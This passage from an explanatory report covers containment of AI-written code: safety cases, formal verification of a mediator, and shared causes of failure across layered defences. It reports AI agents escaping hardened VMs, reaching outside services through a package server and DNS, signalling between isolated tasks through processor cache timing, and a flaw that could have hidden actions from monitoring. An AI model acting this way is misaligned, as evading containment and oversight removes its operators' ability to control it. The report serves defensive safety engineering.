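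The link to the real escape is much weaker. According to Blain, Anthropic has described the escape only as a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit", and the claim that it involved an arithmetic error comes from secondary accounts. He claims that COBALT would have flagged the flaw if three things are true: the sandbox's source code was in C or C++ that the tool can read, the escape used an arithmetic error, and the error fits a pattern the tool covers. He had no access to the code, and Anthropic has not confirmed that the escape used an arithmetic error.

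The section on future work then describes the escape, without the earlier caution, as an overflow in network code. The model found that overflow in OpenBSD during separate research, and Anthropic has not connected it with the escape. An assessor should disregard this link.

The tool can still find bugs, and it has led to at least one merged repair. It might be worth running on QEMU or parts of the Linux kernel, which are written in C, but it can't analyze Firecracker, which is written in Rust, or gVisor, which is written in Go.

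### What a safety case contains

A single proof rarely covers everything an operator wants to claim, so the operator needs an argument that connects the proof with other evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy.

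OpenAI took up the idea after its agents' escapes. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

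OpenAI's containment guidelines recommend more than testing the sandbox. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should use versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox, its surrounding infrastructure, the network perimeter, and every service the model could access, such as an internet cache. They should also store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them. Several senior managers, any of whom can veto the training run, should review the case, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

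The advice about other services follows from the July incident, in which the agents got out through a package server. The advice about pausing has a precedent from 20 September, when an agent reached a public chatbot through DNS. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) explains that the automatic stop had not worked as planned. A safety case should therefore give the measured time until a run stops as well as the time until somebody notices a problem.

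OpenAI wrote the guidelines for training runs, not for deployed products, but an operator can apply the parts about containment to any sandbox.

#### A case for the example mediator

Suppose the AI-written code runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network device and no shared folder. Its only channel leads to the mediator on the host, which opens workspace files and passes package requests to the proxy. The operator wants to claim that, in any year, the code has at most a small agreed probability of causing an outside effect that the three rules forbid. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic also wanted to conclude with a bound on a probability if possible.

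| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The rules forbid what the operator wants to forbid | Example runs for each rule, which the operator has read | A file of passwords in the workspace |
| 2. The mediator allows only what the rules allow | The design proof, code generated from it, and differential tests | A parser that passes one path to the proved code and opens another |
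| 3. No effect gets out by another route | A list of every device and channel, fuzzing records, and attempted escapes | A flaw in Firecracker, KVM or the proxy |
| 4. The operator stops a run soon after an escape | Rehearsals with a planted escape and the time each took to stop | An alert that nobody acts on |
| 5. The evidence applies to the sandbox running today | A daily comparison of versions and settings | An update that turns on an untested device |

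Claims 2 and 3 together cover every outside effect: claim 2 covers those that pass through the mediator, and claim 3 covers the rest. Claim 1 ensures that the rules are worth enforcing, and claim 4 limits the damage if one of the other claims is wrong.

Only claim 2 rests on a proof. Claim 3 depends on tests of far more code, so the whole case can't be stronger than those tests. The proof doesn't cover Firecracker, so however impressive it is, it gives a reviewer no reason to be more confident in claim 3.

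Recent evidence suggests caution about that layer. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI as wanting its boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company's strongest models attacked that boundary, escaping from hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet and exchanging messages between isolated tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that OpenAI disclosed and fixed flaws in several virtual machines. Claim 3 should therefore never rule out escape from a microVM.

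The reviewer should be someone who did not build the sandbox and can stop its use. Repairs need independent checks too. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A safety case should treat such a repair as only the developer's claim until a reviewer has retried the original attack.

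### Two layers and their shared causes

An operator who doubts the microVM can add a second layer, such as a filter on a separate machine that blocks all network traffic except to the registries the proxy approves. The second layer helps less if both layers can fail for the same reasons.

Take invented figures, and suppose that each layer fails with probability 0.1 in a year. If the failures are independent, the probability that both layers fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or about once in 100 years. Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both layers at once. The shared cause has a probability of 0.02, and each layer has a further 0.08 of its own. The joint probability is about 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0264, or once in 38 years. Most of it comes from the shared cause, which affects the value of any improvement:

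| Change | Calculation | Probability that all layers fail in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 | 0.026 |
| Halve one layer's own failures | 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.08 | 0.023 |
| Add a third layer with the same shared cause | 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 | 0.021 |
| Halve the shared failures | 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.08 | 0.016 |

Proving the mediator correct is an improvement of the second kind. It can remove many of one layer's own failures, but no proof about a single layer can bring the total below 0.02 as long as the shared cause remains.

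To find shared causes, the assessor can look for any one thing whose failure would disable both layers:

- A common kernel: if the filter ran on the same host as the microVM, one flaw in the host's Linux kernel could defeat both.
- A common proxy: both layers let the proxy's traffic through, so code that takes over the proxy has passed the microVM's boundary and needs only a gap in the list of registries.
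- A common administrator: one person, script or password may configure both layers, and so make the same mistake in both or give an attacker control of both.
- A common library: OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that Node.js, Bun and Envoy all use. A mediator on Node.js behind an Envoy proxy would have had the same flaw in two places.

After the September incident, OpenAI blocked the DNS route at two independent levels, either of which should be enough alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already reported that the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. Both steps lower the risk that a single cause defeats more than one layer. Some shared connections remain because, as Diario TI notes, operating and monitoring the experiments requires links to outside networks.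 If both layers make an exception for the same link, that link could cause both to fail.

The calculation also treats failures as accidents. An AI agent that has broken through one layer may then search for a flaw in the next, with more rights than before. The assessor should therefore test the second layer from the position of an attacker who already controls the first, and use that result in place of the 0.08.

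### Whether to spend on proof first

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the only way to guarantee control of very capable AI is to build AI systems and hardware that are proved to meet specified requirements, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. They expect AI to do most of the proving. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) divide the task into three parts: a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification under the world model.

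In results from 2026, AI agents wrote the proofs for a small agent framework and for several solver checkers. This weakens the objection that too few people can write such proofs. Moon and Varshney cite Dalrymple and colleagues on this shortage and present their pipeline as a way around it. They compare a verified framework to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control fails, whatever the cause.

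The comparison also illustrates the opposing case, because control rods work only if nothing has bent them, and somebody has to inspect them to know that. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the threats that worry people most involve a physical world that nobody can model or measure accurately enough. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's real-world safety is "probably infeasible".

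This objection is strong against proofs that an AI system will never cause harm, but weaker against proofs about a sandbox. Processors are designed to follow a written specification, and "open only files in this folder" is far easier to state than "do no harm". But a formal model still differs from the physical machine. In OpenAI's tests, isolated agents communicated by changing what was in a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load. A formal model without a clock or a cache can't represent that channel.

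Others would spend first on small interfaces, several layers and fast patching. OpenAI has moved in this direction since July. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the Hugging Face incident showed why "we should not rely on sandboxing alone", and the company combines restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network perimeters with monitoring. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

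This approach has had failures too. The September escape happened a month after OpenAI described its stronger network controls. Patching also depends on other developers releasing their fixes. Brotli's developers fixed the cause of the flaw in their source code in February, before anyone knew it affected security, but did not release a new version at the time. An operator who installed every release promptly would still have been exposed. Supporters of proof can fairly reply that attack tests find only the routes that testers try.

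Blain argues that a sandbox's safety can't depend on the model's behaviour alone, so developers must formally verify the containment around it. But the infrastructure is too large to verify fully any time soon. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* gives proofs about AI-written code a smaller role, which is to make the code's proposals usually correct so that the mediator refuses fewer of them.

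Moon and Varshney developed containment verification, but even they recommend combining it with a sandbox. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, as evidence that auditing a sandbox is not enough. A proof about an agent framework would not have removed that flaw, because the kernel lies beneath the framework, and Moon and Varshney still rely on a sandbox at that level.

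The practical disagreement is about where to spend effort next. For the example mediator, the design proof should come first, because it is short and every other claim in the safety case relies on the mediator. After that, separating the proxy, passwords and host kernel that the layers share will probably reduce the risk more than extending the proof downwards. A full proof is easier to justify for a cloud company whose isolation code is small, changes rarely and protects every customer, because the work is spread over millions of virtual machines and a single flaw would affect all of them.
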